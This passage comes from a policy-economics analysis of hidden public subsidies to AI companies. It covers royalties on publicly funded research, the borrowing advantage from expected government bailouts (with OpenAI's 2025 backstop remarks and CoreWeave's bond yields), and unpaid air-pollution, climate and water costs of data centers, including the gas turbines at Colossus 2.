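The royalty is more than 500 times the historical cost of the successful program. Historical cost is the best guide to what taxpayers gave up. Replacement cost limits what a company would pay, since it could do the research itself for $3.2 billion instead of paying $12.5 billion in royalties. A company might still pay more than $3.2 billion to avoid waiting ten years for the results. The royalty and equity figures depend on a percentage the analyst chooses.

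One real case gives a rough idea of that percentage. NSF grants supported the Stanford research that led to Google's search engine. Stanford licensed the patent to Google for 1.8 million shares, less than 1 percent of the company, and sold the shares for $336 million. The money went to the university rather than the Treasury because American law lets universities own inventions they make with federal grants.

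The methods give much closer results for experimental data than for ideas, which can cost little to produce. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialized model that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 170,000 structures in a public archive. At roughly $100,000 per structure, a commonly used estimate, determining them again would cost about $17 billion. Each structure took laboratory work, and laboratories spent sums of that order, so the historical cost is also in the billions.

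### Should the public get a share of the profits?

Economists have mostly found high returns to public research. For a 1991 study, Edwin Mansfield asked 76 large American firms which of their innovations had depended on recent academic research. They said about 11 percent of their new products and 9 percent of their new processes would have been impossible or substantially delayed without it. Mansfield put the yearly return to society at 28 percent. Azoulay and colleagues (2019) used quirks in how the National Institutes of Health ranks grant applications to isolate the effect of funding, and found that an extra $10 million led to 2.7 more private-sector patents. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) compared changes in federal research budgets with later productivity and estimated returns of 150 to 300 percent on nondefense research.

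Jones and Summers (2020) used a simpler calculation for all research, public and private. If a year's research permanently raises output by that year's growth rate, then

> benefit per dollar = (growth rate ÷ discount rate) ÷ share of GDP spent on research

With growth of 1.8 percent, a discount rate of 5 percent and 2.7 percent of GDP spent on research, each dollar of that spending returns about $13. They consider it hard to get the estimate below $4, even with cautious assumptions about delays and about the other investment that growth requires. None of these studies measures the return on AI grants. The studies are good evidence for funding more research, but a high return to society doesn't show who owes money to whom.

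The economist Mariana Mazzucato argues in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that governments take the early risks and should share in the rewards, so that the successes help pay for the failures. The legal scholar Katharina Pistor, writing in Project Syndicate, accuses companies of getting a free ride on public science. Pistor's example is AlphaFold, which relied on public data but is covered by patents that DeepMind holds. DeepMind has made the model's code and predictions freely available, which returns some of the benefit in kind. Pistor also wants the public to have a say in how companies use its research, which a royalty alone would not provide.

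The usual reply is that free use is the purpose of the funding. Companies underinvest in basic research because they can't keep most of the benefits, so governments pay for it and give the results away. A fee would discourage some valuable uses without saving any public money, and would be almost impossible to collect from a foreign company that had only read a paper. Companies also pay tax on what they earn from the research. At the 21 percent federal rate, tax on $114 million of profit would cover the $24 million program in the example, although that tax also has to fund everything else the government does.

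That repayment is weakest when the research and the profits are in different countries. Canada funded CIFAR, but many of the companies that profited most from its work are American and pay much of their tax in the United States. Canada did get its own AI industry, and Bengio credits government support for it in a statement published by NSERC, the country's science funding agency.

The reply is convincing for research that is already public, because a retroactive royalty would in effect be a new tax on AI companies and should be judged as one. Mazzucato's argument is stronger for future support that only some companies can use, such as factory grants, exclusive data or time on a government supercomputer. A government can ask for shares or a fee before it provides such support. The United States did ask Intel for shares, but belatedly.

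## Would governments rescue AI companies, and what is that expectation worth?

A government can lower a company's costs without paying it anything. If lenders believe that taxpayers would cover their losses in a crisis, they accept a lower interest rate, and the company saves money every year even if the crisis never comes. Economists who study banks call this saving an implicit subsidy. Their other term, "funding advantage", is clearer here because "implicit subsidy" could be mistaken for unpriced harm.

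Under the definitions used for fuel, a funding advantage is closer to an explicit subsidy. The borrower pays less than the cost of supplying the loan, including the risk of default, and the government stands ready to cover the gap. The gap does not appear in any budget until the government pays, whereas US law requires federal agencies to record the expected cost of a formal guarantee when they grant it.

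### How to calculate a funding advantage

> yearly funding advantage = debt × (interest rate if nobody expected a rescue − actual interest rate)

For a company with $100 billion of debt, the saving depends on the assumed cut in the rate:

| Cut in the interest rate | Saving per year | Present value of five years' savings, at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $100 million | $0.4 billion |
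| 0.5 points | $500 million | $2.2 billion |
| 1 point | $1 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 2 points | $2 billion | $8.7 billion |

A company's debt and interest rate are easy to look up, but nobody can observe the rate it would pay if lenders expected no rescue. Researchers estimate that rate from similar borrowers that nobody expects a government to save. For banks, the estimates have been unstable. In 2014, the IMF estimated that the expectation of rescue saved the largest American banks up to $70 billion a year. The US Government Accountability Office compared large and small banks' borrowing costs in 42 ways that same year. In all 42, large banks borrowed more cheaply during the 2008 crisis, but in more than half, they borrowed less cheaply from 2011 to 2013.

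An analyst can also build the cut from its causes:

> cut in the rate ≈ yearly chance of default × share of the loan lost × chance that a rescue repays the lenders

The next table applies this to three invented companies, each with $100 billion of debt and lenders who would lose 60 percent of their money in a default.

| Borrower | Yearly chance of default | Chance of rescue | Cut in the rate | Saving per year |
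|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-rich technology giant | 0.2% | 50% | 0.06 points | $60 million |
| AI developer that loses money | 4% | 30% | 0.72 points | $720 million |
| Company that rents out AI chips | 15% | 5% | 0.45 points | $450 million |

The expectation of a government rescue is worth most to a financially weak company that officials think the country can't lose, which describes OpenAI better than Google. A giant like Google gains little from the expectation because it will almost never need a rescue. A chip renter gains less than its risk would suggest because the government would probably let it fail.

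### What OpenAI asked for

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, explained on stage why a company would want a formal guarantee. OpenAI was planning an expansion costing more than $1 trillion, according to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government backstop* quotes Friar as saying that a government backstop "can really drop the cost of the financing" and also let a company borrow more for the same amount of equity. She answered "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

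A guarantee is worth more if it lets a company borrow more as well as borrow at a lower rate. Suppose lenders would finance 60 percent of a $10 billion data center without a guarantee and 90 percent with one, and the guarantee cuts the interest rate by 2 percentage points. The lower rate would save $120 million a year on a $6 billion loan, but $180 million on a $9 billion loan. Shareholders would also put up only $1 billion instead of $4 billion, so they would have much less to lose if the project failed.

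Friar soon withdrew the idea. "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments," she wrote, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*, adding that the word "backstop" had muddied her point. Wheeler (2025), in *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*, reports that she still referred to government "playing their part" in building industrial capacity. OpenAI had also already written to the White House in March 2025 to recommend tax credits, loans and other federal support for companies building AI infrastructure, according to Senator Warren's office (2026).

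### What officials have said and done

The Trump administration rejected the idea within days. Anonymous officials said a backstop was not on the table, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, wrote publicly that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because other developers would replace any that failed. A few weeks later, he wrote that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that a reversal "would risk recession." A lender could reasonably take that warning as a reason to doubt that the government would refuse a bailout.

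Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has played down the danger but has not ruled out a government response. He dismissed the possibility of "systemic" risks from the AI boom (Ruberry, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*, 2026). When asked on October 28, 2026, about AI debt with double-digit yields, he said that his team was monitoring it and that it was no problem, because the companies in trouble were a very small part of the industry (东方财富网, *新云厂商将迎倒闭潮？*, 2026). If he is right, the government has little reason to save those companies, but his answer leaves open what it would do if a much larger one failed. In September he had also refused to give AI developers a "liability shield" (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026), but that concerned liability for harm to other people, not developers' debts.

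Public credit has meanwhile gone to companies that supply power. In October 2025, the Energy Department guaranteed $1.6 billion in borrowing by AEP's transmission business to rebuild about 5,000 miles of power lines. In November, it announced a $1 billion loan to Constellation Energy to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose electricity Microsoft had agreed in 2024 to buy. If a private lender would have charged Constellation one percentage point more in interest, the loan saves it $10 million a year. Microsoft probably gets little of that saving, because it signed its contract before the loan.

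The US government may also become a part-owner of OpenAI. In July, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher 2026) covered a report that the company might transfer shares to the government. At OpenAI's $840 billion valuation from earlier in the year, a 5 percent stake would be worth $42 billion. Shareholders normally get paid only after lenders, so a government that wanted to protect its stake would have to protect OpenAI's lenders first.

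A government can help a failing company without extending credit. The legal scholar Cheryl Block distinguishes overt bailouts, such as loan guarantees and share purchases, from covert ones, such as tax relief and exemptions from regulation. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, use "bailout" for a bill before Congress that they consider full of giveaways to the industry. If the bill would help healthy companies as much as failing ones, the label fits poorly, and analysts should count any subsidy in it as an ordinary one.

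### Is AI too strategic to fail?

Most people who predict a rescue want to prevent one. The most detailed treatment of the subject is *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, which Matthew Scherer wrote for the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies. Scherer expects AI companies to justify a bailout by arguing that America must beat China, that the industry is too big to fail, and that its collapse would spread through the financial system. Yau and colleagues argue that federal policy has already created a sense that AI is "too strategic to fail." Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a policy organization critical of the industry, says the government is "almost committing to underwrite this market no matter what." Kak's evidence is the administration's AI Action Plan, which presents AI development as a contest with China. The plan makes a rescue easier to justify,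 but it contains no promise to lenders.

The best precedent for the strategic argument is Lockheed. In 1971, Congress guaranteed $250 million of loans to the defense company, about $1.9 billion in today's money, because it considered Lockheed essential to national security. A year earlier, Congress had refused to save the Penn Central railroad, even though President Nixon and the Federal Reserve supported a rescue. An AI developer with military customers resembles Lockheed more than Penn Central.

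Silicon Valley Bank is a more recent example of officials going further than they had promised. Federal insurance covered deposits only up to $250,000, and nearly 90 percent of the bank's deposits were above that limit. When the bank failed in March 2023, regulators guaranteed all its deposits over a weekend. The deposit insurer absorbed an estimated $20 billion of losses. The Open Markets Institute argues that the bank was not large or connected enough to threaten the financial system, and that regulators protected its depositors because they were wealthy and influential. If so, technology investors could expect similar treatment in the future.

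Because of that history, some campaigners want a commitment now. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asks Democrats to rule out public money for the industry under any circumstances. Such a promise would remove the funding advantage only if lenders believed it. Even a government that sincerely promises to let a company fail may change its mind when the failure is about to cause a recession.

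There are also good reasons to expect no rescue. Technology companies don't hold the deposits that households use to pay bills, so a bankruptcy court can usually reorganize them without freezing the payment system. They also employ few people for their size. Nvidia and Alphabet together have about 230,000 employees, fewer than General Motors had in 2008, while OpenAI has roughly 4,000. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta earn large profits from other businesses, and any of them could buy a failed developer's models and chips.

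The Open Markets Institute's further claim that generative AI has little strategic value is much weaker. It relies partly on errors found at Pentagon-sponsored hackathons in 2023 and 2024, and models have improved enormously since then. It also cites a recent Army War College paper, based on wargames, which warns that commanders rely too much on flawed output from AI agents. That is a reason to use the agents carefully, but it doesn't show that they have little strategic value. A better argument is that the government could keep the technology without repaying the lenders. After Penn Central went bankrupt, Congress salvaged the useful parts of the railroad. General Motors and Chrysler received most of $80 billion in federal support in 2009, but they still went through bankruptcy and restructured their debts. Even if Washington would never let OpenAI's models disappear, the company's lenders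 could still lose money, and the funding advantage depends only on the chance that they get repaid.

The chance of a rescue could also depend on who the lenders are. The Open Markets Institute cites a projection that private credit funds, which lend money from insurers, pension funds and rich investors, will put about $800 billion into AI data centers over three years. If a crash threatened the insurers, officials might rescue them and let the data center companies fail. Insurers who expected a rescue would have less reason to avoid risky AI loans, so AI companies would still borrow more cheaply, as would the insurers' other risky borrowers.

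A funding advantage is mostly a transfer from taxpayers to companies and their investors, but it can also waste resources. Investors who expect to share their losses with the public will fund projects they would otherwise reject. Congress bailed out the airlines after the September 11 attacks. In the decade before the COVID pandemic, they spent 96 percent of their free cash flow on dividends and share buybacks, and then they received another bailout.

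### What the credit markets showed in autumn 2026

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of AI companies' funding advantage. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 offered some evidence, because investors had to judge how much protection they had.

CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, was the most exposed large borrower. It had $35.6 billion of debt in June, when it issued a bond yielding 9.675 percent, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). A bond's yield is the return a buyer gets at its current price, so it rises when investors sell. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) reports that on October 14, CoreWeave's yields passed 15 percent and its shares lost about 15.5 percent. The average yield for companies with low credit ratings was 8.41 percent that day (EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s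 High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026)). Lenders plainly considered CoreWeave's debt much riskier than the government's.

The price of insuring debt against default gives a similar picture. Owen (2026), in *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*, summarizes figures that CNBC published in early November:

| Company | Approximate yearly cost of insuring $100 million of debt |
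|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1.4 million |
| Oracle | $3 million |
| CoreWeave | $11 million |

Nvidia's cost had risen 76 percent in a month and Amazon's 44 percent, both from low levels. If investors had been certain that the US government would protect these companies' lenders, bad news about data centers should hardly have moved these costs.

But these prices can't show that the funding advantage is zero. If lenders would lose 60 percent in a default, CoreWeave's $11 million price is consistent with an 18 percent yearly chance of default and no chance of a rescue, but also with a 25 percent yearly chance of running out of money and about a one-in-four chance that the government would step in. Investors also want compensation for bearing risk, which raises the price in both cases.

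Changes in borrowing costs over time don't show whether lenders expect a rescue either. *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Applied Digital, which was building a data center for CoreWeave, borrowed $1.59 billion at 7 percent in June 2026. The comparable rate had been 10 percent in November 2025, the month officials ruled out a backstop. Borrowing became cheaper after the denials, so either lenders had never counted on a rescue or better business prospects outweighed losing that expectation. CNBC linked the rise in insurance costs in November 2026 to politics, since incoming governors in Ohio, Texas and Georgia seemed likely to put more obstacles in the way of data centers. Those obstacles would raise the chance of default whether or not anyone expected a bailout.

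Even slightly lower interest rates would be worth a lot to the industry because it borrows so much. Goldman Sachs counts $296 billion of bonds issued in 2026 by the largest cloud companies, according to Owen. If an expected rescue cut the rate on those bonds by 0.1 percentage points, the companies would save about $300 million a year. To test for this effect, researchers would have to compare the rates on the cloud companies' bonds with those paid by equally profitable and indebted companies in industries that no government calls strategic.

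## How much pollution and water damage goes unpaid?

The power plants that supply data centers also harm people who get nothing in return. Some live hundreds of miles downwind of the smoke, and others will live in a hotter climate decades from now. The most detailed estimate for the United States comes from *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026), which puts the damage in 2025 at $24.6 billion. This figure measures gross external damages, the dollar value of harm from air pollution and greenhouse gases before subtracting any payments for abatement or permits.

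### From electricity to deaths and dollars

Muller starts with about 2,800 operating data centers in a commercial database and estimates how much electricity each one uses:

> megawatt-hours per year = megawatts of computing equipment × overhead × 8,760 hours × load factor

The overhead covers cooling and other building systems. The load factor is the average share of capacity that a center uses, which Muller sets at 55 percent. A center with 100 megawatts of equipment and an overhead of 1.3 would use about 626,000 megawatt-hours a year.

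Muller then works out what power plants emitted to produce that electricity. Each grid region's emission rate is its plants' total emissions divided by its total generation, including nuclear and wind power. Multiplying this rate by a center's electricity use gives the center's share of the emissions.

Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so the climate cost is just the number of tonnes times the social cost of carbon, about $190. Local pollution takes more work, because the harm depends on who breathes it. A model called AP4 estimates how sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and other gases turn into fine particles, how far the particles travel, and how much they add to the air in each county. These particles are small enough to get deep into the lungs, and they raise the risk of dying from heart and lung disease. For each age group in each county, the model calculates

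> extra deaths = people × normal death rate × (1 − 1/e^(β × added particles))

where β measures how strongly particles affect death rates. Muller takes it from a long-running study of Americans in cleaner and dirtier cities. Suppose a county has a million people, 10,000 of whom normally die each year. If β is 0.0064 and data centers add 0.05 micrograms of particles to each cubic meter of air, about 3.2 more people die. At roughly $10 million per death, the value of a statistical life in US policy, the county's damage is $32 million.

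Across all counties, local pollution comes to $4.6 billion, which implies about 460 deaths a year. Greenhouse gases make up the other $20.0 billion. News coverage has conflated the two. *Data centers are dealing hidden damage to environmental and public health* (Bove, 2026) refers to the whole $25 billion as health costs, although less than a fifth of it comes from deaths caused by dirty air.

The damage averages 9.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. In six of the ten states whose data centers do the most damage, including Texas and Ohio, charging for the full damage would more than double the average commercial price of electricity.

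### The carbon price decides most of the total

Dividing $20.0 billion by $190 a tonne gives about 105 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Muller also tries an older government estimate of $50 a tonne, which lowers the carbon cost to $5.3 billion. Adding the unchanged $4.6 billion for local pollution gives a total of $9.9 billion.

Much of the gap between $190 and $50 comes from the discount rate. The older $50 estimate discounts future losses at 3 percent a year, and the newer $190 estimate at about 2 percent. A century from now, $100 of damage counts as about $5 today at 3 percent and about $14 at 2 percent. The table also includes the $85 that the IMF uses to calculate fuel subsidies.

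| Change to the estimate | Climate damage | Local air pollution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20.0 billion | $4.6 billion | $24.6 billion |
| Carbon at $85 a tonne | $9.0 billion | $4.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Carbon at $50 a tonne | $5.3 billion | $4.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Load factor of 75 percent | $27.3 billion | $6.3 billion | $33.6 billion |
| Particles more deadly (higher β) | $20.0 billion | $10.7 billion | $30.7 billion |

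Muller's range of $10 billion to $33 billion comes from changing one assumption at a time. Using the higher load factor and the higher β together would raise the total to about $42 billion.

The load factor is the easiest assumption to check, because other researchers have estimated electricity use in different ways. Cryptocurrency mining accounts for 51 of Muller's 251 terawatt-hours, which leaves about 200 for all other data centers in 2025. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) uses shipments of servers and chips to estimate that data centers, excluding cryptocurrency, used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024 and will use 464 in 2028. Steady growth between those figures would mean about 240 in 2025. Muller's electricity figure looks slightly low, if anything, and using 240 would raise the damage to between $28 billion and $29 billion.

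### How much of the damage comes from AI?

Muller attributes 15 percent of the damage to AI, or $3.7 billion from 38 terawatt-hours of energy use. This share has much weaker support than the rest of the calculation. *Data Centre Energy Use* (Kamiya and Coroamă, 2025), a review of more than a hundred publications, reports that AI used 5 to 15 percent of the world's data center energy in 2023. Muller used the top of that global range as the U.S. share for 2025.

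Kamiya and Coroamă also exclude cryptocurrency mining, whereas Muller's $24.6 billion includes $5.2 billion of damage from it. Subtracting that leaves $19.4 billion, 15 percent of which is $2.9 billion.

AI's share of non-cryptocurrency data center electricity has probably risen since 2023. Kamiya and Coroamă consider 35 to 50 percent plausible for 2030. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the capacity of specialized AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months, according to International Energy Agency tracking. If AI's share had already reached 35 percent in 2025, it would account for $6.8 billion of the damage, compared with $1 billion at 5 percent. Frontier AI is responsible for only part of either amount, and developers don't publish the figures needed to calculate how much.

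### Which power plants does a data center use?

Muller applies a region's average emissions rate to the electricity its data centers use. Suppose half of a region's power comes from nuclear plants that always run at full output and half from gas. The average kilowatt-hour is half as dirty as gas power. But the nuclear plants can't produce any more, so if a new data center opens, gas plants supply all the extra electricity. The emissions per kilowatt-hour of this extra output are called the marginal rate. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid (2026), in *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, argue that the marginal rate better measures how added demand affects the air.

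*The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) uses marginal emission rates for 13 grid regions, ranging from 0.41 to 0.67 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Muller's average works out to 0.42. At 0.55, near the middle of the range, climate damage from 251 terawatt-hours would be about $26 billion, compared with $20 billion at Muller's average.

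Marginal estimates of local pollution damage range from about $4 to $17 per megawatt-hour, below Muller's average of $18. The difference may be because the plants that respond to new demand mostly burn gas, which produces much less soot and sulfur than coal, but the two papers also use different pollution models. At $10 per megawatt-hour, local damage would be $2.5 billion. Switching to marginal rates would raise the total to roughly $29 billion and make it depend even more on the carbon price.

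The right rate depends on the purpose. Average rates divide existing pollution fairly among all electricity users, including data centers that opened 20 years ago. Marginal rates are better for deciding whether to build another data center, at least until utilities respond by building new power plants, which may be cleaner or dirtier than the old ones.

Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues also calculate that 97 percent of the growth in carbon emissions from announced data centers through 2030 comes from the centers' size, and only 3 percent from their locations. They conclude that nudging developers toward cleaner regions would do little, but the 3 percent shows only that developers don't plan to move to much dirtier regions. Moving to cleaner ones could still help. If the average center has a marginal emissions rate of 0.55 tons, building in the cleanest region instead would cut its emissions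 by a quarter.

### Clean-power contracts and permits

Technology companies buy a lot of wind and solar power, but Muller's regional averages don't account for an individual company's purchases. A company deserves credit if its promise to buy the power gets a new wind farm built, because that lowers emissions. If the wind farm already existed, the company has only bought the right to call its electricity clean.

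The location of new clean power also matters for health. A new wind farm in Texas can offset the carbon dioxide from a data center in Virginia, because carbon dioxide has the same climate effect wherever it is emitted. But the wind farm does not reduce the pollution breathed by people in West Virginia who live near the coal plants that supply Virginia. The companies are also signing more gas deals, which S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) describes as a test of their environmental goals.

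Some power plants already pay for part of their pollution through cap-and-trade programs, which limit total emissions and require plants to hold a permit for each tonne they emit. If a permit costs $20 and a tonne does $190 of damage, the unpaid part is $170. But under a strict cap, a data center's extra demand raises the permit price instead of adding climate damage. When the data center causes a gas plant to emit more, the plant has to buy permits from somebody else, who then has to emit less, so total emissions stay the same.

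Muller estimates pollution damage in Virginia at 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. The state's 1.1-cent electricity tax would cover about an eighth of that if it were counted against pollution instead of the sales-tax exemption.

### Two other estimates of the deaths

*Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost to health but not climate damage. It uses a screening model from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and, like Muller, averages emissions for each region. It also counts exhaust from data centers' backup diesel generators. *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study involving researchers at MIT, instead simulates which power plants run to meet data centers' demand and then models atmospheric chemistry in detail.

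| Study | Year covered | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Muller | 2025 | About 460 from fine particles |
| Han and colleagues | 2023 | 433 from all pollutants |
| Chen and colleagues | 2023 | 513 from fine particles and 137 from ozone |

Three different models therefore produce estimates of hundreds of deaths a year. The models share some of the same research on how particles affect death rates, so their estimates are less independent than they look. But the estimates are much closer to each other than those of climate damage are.

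Han and colleagues put the health cost at $6.7 billion, about 45 percent more than Muller's figure for local pollution, even though they estimate fewer deaths. Their total works out at $15 million per death, partly because they also count illnesses such as asthma. They project a cost of $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion in 2028, which may be too high because the EPA model's baseline emissions reflect regulations as of May 2018. They describe the national burden as modest, and their 2023 figure is 1.3 percent of the health damage from all fuel burned in American power plants, factories and buildings.

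Both studies find that the harm often occurs far from the data centers. Chen and colleagues find the largest increases in particles in the Midwest, where coal plants supply some of the extra power and where ammonia in the air helps particles form.

### The turbines at Colossus 2

National estimates based on grid power miss the growing pollution from gas burned at data centers. Some developers burn gas on site because connecting a large data center to the grid can take years. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes many such projects, most of them in the United States.

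One of the biggest gas turbine sites powers Colossus 2, a data center owned by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The turbines are in Southaven, Mississippi, close to the Tennessee border, and had a capacity of about 1.8 gigawatts by July 2026. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures their pollution using a satellite that scans North America hourly during daylight. The paper compares nitrogen dioxide within 5 kilometers of the turbines with the level 10 to 20 kilometers away, and checks how that difference changed from the same days and hours in 2024 and 2025.

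Between April and July 2026, nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by about 49 percent. Data from a second satellite showed that the increase was the most unusual at any of 656 American urban locations since 2020. There is strong evidence that the turbines caused the increase. Pollution rose as more turbines arrived, and it spread downwind and was worst when the wind was weak. Two other power plants nearby would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce the same increase.

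About 116,000 people live in the pollution hotspot, two-thirds of them in Tennessee and three-quarters of them Black. The nearest government monitor for nitrogen dioxide is 25 kilometers away.

Qiang and colleagues based their death estimate on a list of the turbines, not on the satellite data. They estimated that the turbines together emit 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, then used an air-quality model to calculate how many people die from the resulting particles. They got about 4.4 deaths a year, valued at $49 million. Only 18 percent of these deaths occur in Mississippi, which authorized the turbines, while 35 percent occur in Tennessee and the rest in other states. A newer estimate of how deadly particles are would nearly double the total, to 8.5 deaths a year. The count leaves out ozone, soot that comes directly from the turbines, and childhood asthma.

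It also leaves out climate damage. The emission figures imply that the turbines produce about 590 megawatts on average, or 5.2 terawatt-hours a year. Efficient gas plants emit about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, according to Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, and simple turbines generally emit more. At $190 a tonne, the climate damage would be at least $390 million a year, eight times the estimated health damage. Nearly all of this damage comes from frontier AI, so we don't have to guess AI's share here.

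### How a "temporary" label makes clean equipment look too expensive

Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes about 90 percent of the nitrogen oxides from a turbine's exhaust by mixing in ammonia and passing the gas over a catalyst. Fourteen of the turbines at Southaven have it. The others produce about 78 percent of the site's electricity and 98 percent of its nitrogen oxides. Qiang and colleagues calculate that fitting SCR to all of them would prevent 88 percent of the deaths.

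Mississippi doesn't require SCR because it classifies the turbines as mobile equipment, which may stay at a site for less than a year. Federal rules have a similar category for stays of up to two years. The owner pays for most of the SCR up front, but the health benefits come gradually over the turbine's life. The result of a cost-benefit test therefore depends on how many years it includes:

| Period counted | Benefit per dollar spent on SCR for a new turbine |
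|---|---|
| One year | $0.18 |
| Two years | $0.33 to $0.34 |
| 30 years | $1.49 to $1.62 |

At a 7 percent discount rate, the health benefits of SCR equipment take nine or ten years to exceed its cost, so it isn't worth buying for a single temporary stay. But the turbines are used for much longer than a year. The company that leases them out depreciates them over 25 years, and one of its contracts with another data center could last 18. If the assessment for each new site covers only one year, a turbine could run for decades without SCR ever passing the cost test.

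State borders create the same problem. If Mississippi counted only harm to its own residents, SCR would return less than 30 cents on the dollar even over 30 years. The equipment passes only if the test includes both later years and people in other states.

The 30-year result assumes that the turbines stay in use and do similar harm wherever they go next. SCR would be worth less if they moved somewhere remote. Ammonia that escapes from the equipment also forms particles, which could lower the return to between $1.20 and $1.47. Qiang and colleagues suggest that the same emission limits should apply to a turbine at every site, so that buyers would know the rules in advance. SCR is also cheaper to install on a new turbine than to add later.

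In Qiang and colleagues' main model, the Southaven turbines without selective catalytic reduction (SCR) do about as much health damage per megawatt-hour as the regional grid, which still burns coal. With SCR they would do less, so on-site turbines could be an improvement on the grid.

### Water is a problem of pipes and prices

Many data centers cool their computers by evaporating water. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) projects that American data centers will withdraw 80 billion to 150 billion gallons in 2030 if they use water as intensively as in 2024. That is only about 1 percent of what public water systems withdraw. But data centers evaporate roughly three-quarters of their water, so their share of the water that doesn't return is higher, at 4 to 7 percent.

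A data center's water use peaks on the hottest days, often at six times its daily average and sometimes at more than ten times. A center that averages half a million gallons a day may therefore need pipes and treatment plants that can deliver 3 million. Han and colleagues estimate that data centers will need 697 million to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity between 2024 and 2030. For comparison, New York City's supply averages about 1,000 million gallons a day. If data centers cut their water use per unit of computing by 10 percent a year, the new capacity needed drops to between 227 million and 604 million gallons a day.

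They value the new capacity at around $10 billion, or up to $58 billion if the industry grows quickly and construction is expensive. Spread over 20 years at 5 percent, a one-off construction cost of $10 billion comes to about $800 million a year. Not all of this cost goes unpaid, because data centers often pay for the upgrades. One technology company committed up to $400 million for water systems in Louisiana, and a developer in Wisconsin paid over $100 million.

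Whether other customers pay for a data center's peak water demand depends on how the utility charges. Suppose a factory and a data center each average half a million gallons a day, but the factory's use is steady while the data center's peaks at 3 million. If the utility charges only by the gallon, both get the same bill, although the data center needs six times as much capacity. Other customers cover the cost of the extra capacity, which is an explicit subsidy like the ones in power contracts. A fee for reserved capacity would remove the subsidy.

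An Indiana project will add 25 million gallons a day of water supply for $560 million, and the state is paying part of the cost of the wider project. A data center has a claim on 8 million of those gallons, so its proportional share of the $560 million would be about $180 million.

Some places can't get more water quickly, even with enough money. When a data center asked for 6 million gallons a day in Newton County, Georgia, an official at the water authority said "we just don't have the water." Finding a new source and putting it into service can take 20 years. When water is this scarce, a price that covers only pipes and treatment is too low, because it leaves out what the water was worth to the homes and businesses that can no longer have it. No national estimate of that loss exists, and an estimate from a rainy county would be a poor guide to the loss in a dry one.

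A town that protects its reservoir by refusing to supply water for evaporative cooling may increase air pollution from a power plant elsewhere, because dry cooling uses more electricity. At one company's planned Louisiana campuses, evaporative cooling would cut electricity demand by 25 to 35 percent compared with dry cooling at the time of year when the grid is under most strain.

### Is the damage small compared with what AI produces?

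Muller compares the $3.7 billion of damage attributed to AI with possible gains in US GDP. If AI raises GDP by 1 percent, the damage equals about 1 percent of the gain. If it raises GDP by 0.5 percent, the damage is 2.4 percent of the gain. If it raises GDP by only 0.1 percent, or about $30 billion in a roughly $30 trillion economy, the damage is about 12 percent of the gain.

The increases in GDP are assumptions, and Muller calls the calculation provisional. The damage figure is also for 2025, while the larger productivity forecasts are for 2030. If every data center then in planning opened, total damage would rise to about $45 billion a year. If AI accounted for half of that, its share would be $23 billion, equal to about 8 percent of a 1 percent gain in GDP or three-quarters of a 0.1 percent gain.

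Muller's conclusion is still likely to hold if AI raises output substantially, but it concerns whether AI is worth its pollution and doesn't show whether developers pay for it. Most of the extra output goes to AI companies, their workers and their customers, and an elderly Memphis resident with heart disease may get very little of it. A charge equal to the damage would leave a highly productive industry nearly as large as before, while giving it a reason to buy cleaner power.

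## Which other gains and losses belong in the count?

Training on unlicensed books, job losses and free chatbots are harder to count than exhaust or power lines, because in each case some people gain much of what others lose. An analyst first has to separate these transfers from the net gain or loss.

### Do authors subsidize AI developers?

Developers train language models on books, articles and web pages, and have paid few of the writers. Letting one more company copy a published book costs almost nothing, as with a published research paper. But taxpayers already paid for the research, whereas a novelist has to recover the cost of writing from sales, so copyright lets her charge far more than a copy costs. The right benchmark is the price she is legally entitled to charge, which American courts haven't settled.

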